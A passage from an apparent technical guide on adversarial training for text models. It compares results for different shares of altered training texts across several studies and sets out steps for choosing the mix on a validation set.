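| 0% | 78.2% | 54.0% |
| 10% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 66.6% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.9% |
| 40% | 48.8% | 47.0% |
| 50% | 44.9% | 45.6% |

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh recommend 20% and attribute the decline at higher shares to the model's small size. With a model about eight times larger, the 20% mix raised results from 85.5% to 90.0% on original paragraphs and from 68.9% to 88.4% on altered ones. They say that 20% was best for both models, but they report no results for other shares with the larger one.

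The decline could also come from having too few original examples. If every mix used all 1,779 altered training examples, the 10% mix had about 16,000 originals and the 50% mix only 1,779. The altered training and test questions came from the same collection, so any overlap between them would exaggerate the gains.

Other studies found different limits. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) reports that accuracy on ordinary texts rose until altered texts reached roughly 30%, then fell, for both BERT and a simpler classifier. An early study of images, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), varied the number of altered images in each batch of 32. With four altered images (12.5%), accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 29.7% to 65.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 78%. Altering more than half the batch added little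 robustness and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to another 1%.

A small share of manipulated texts can be enough but may take longer to work. *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023) trained a language model on arithmetic problems, some accompanied by misleading text. Even a small fraction of these misleading problems improved robustness. But below a certain fraction, the model learned to resist them only late in training and did worse on a separate set containing only misleading problems.

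A developer can adjust the balance by changing the share of altered texts or how much weight training gives to errors on them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) varied this weight in a method that trains a model to resist every permitted combination of word changes. Its robust classifier was right on 81% of unaltered IMDB film reviews, compared with 89% after normal training. Giving the robustness objective less weight recovered some of that accuracy but reduced robustness. Adding altered reviews to the training data improved robustness only somewhat.

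The length of training matters too. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained a model on newly altered IMDB reviews in each epoch. The attack's success rate gradually fell as training continued, but so did the model's accuracy on unaltered reviews.

### Choose the mix on a validation set

The best share varies so much between studies that a developer has to find it for each model and task. This requires a validation set, which is a set of texts kept out of training and used to choose between versions of a model. The steps below assume the developer has already estimated the manipulation rate.

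1. Divide the original texts into training, validation and test sets before altering any of them. Otherwise, an altered copy of a validation text could end up in the training set.
2. Have people check the labels on a sample of the altered training texts. If many are wrong, tighten the attack's constraints before generating more.
3. Train models with several altered shares, such as 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Use the same originals each time and add altered texts to them, so that a larger altered share doesn't mean fewer originals. Repeat each share with at least five random seeds.
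4. Run the attack again on each trained model, using the validation texts. Altered texts that fooled the old model may no longer fool the new one, even if a fresh attack would. Include at least one attack that was not used in training.
5. Measure accuracy separately on ordinary and attacked texts, then weight the two by the expected manipulation rate. With a rate of 5%, a single mixed set of 1,000 texts would contain only 50 manipulated ones, too few for a reliable result.
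6. Choose the share with the highest weighted accuracy, and check whether it still wins at the lowest and highest plausible manipulation rates. Use the test set only once, to measure the chosen model.

Weighting accuracy by the share of manipulated text can reverse a recommendation based on robustness alone. If 5% of the paragraphs contained a misleading sentence, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's small model would answer 77.0% of questions correctly without adversarial training, 63.6% with the 10% mix and 63.0% with the 20% mix. The 20% mix is best only when more than 55% of paragraphs are manipulated, and the 10% mix is never best. For their larger model, the 20% mix is better than no adversarial training at every manipulation rate.
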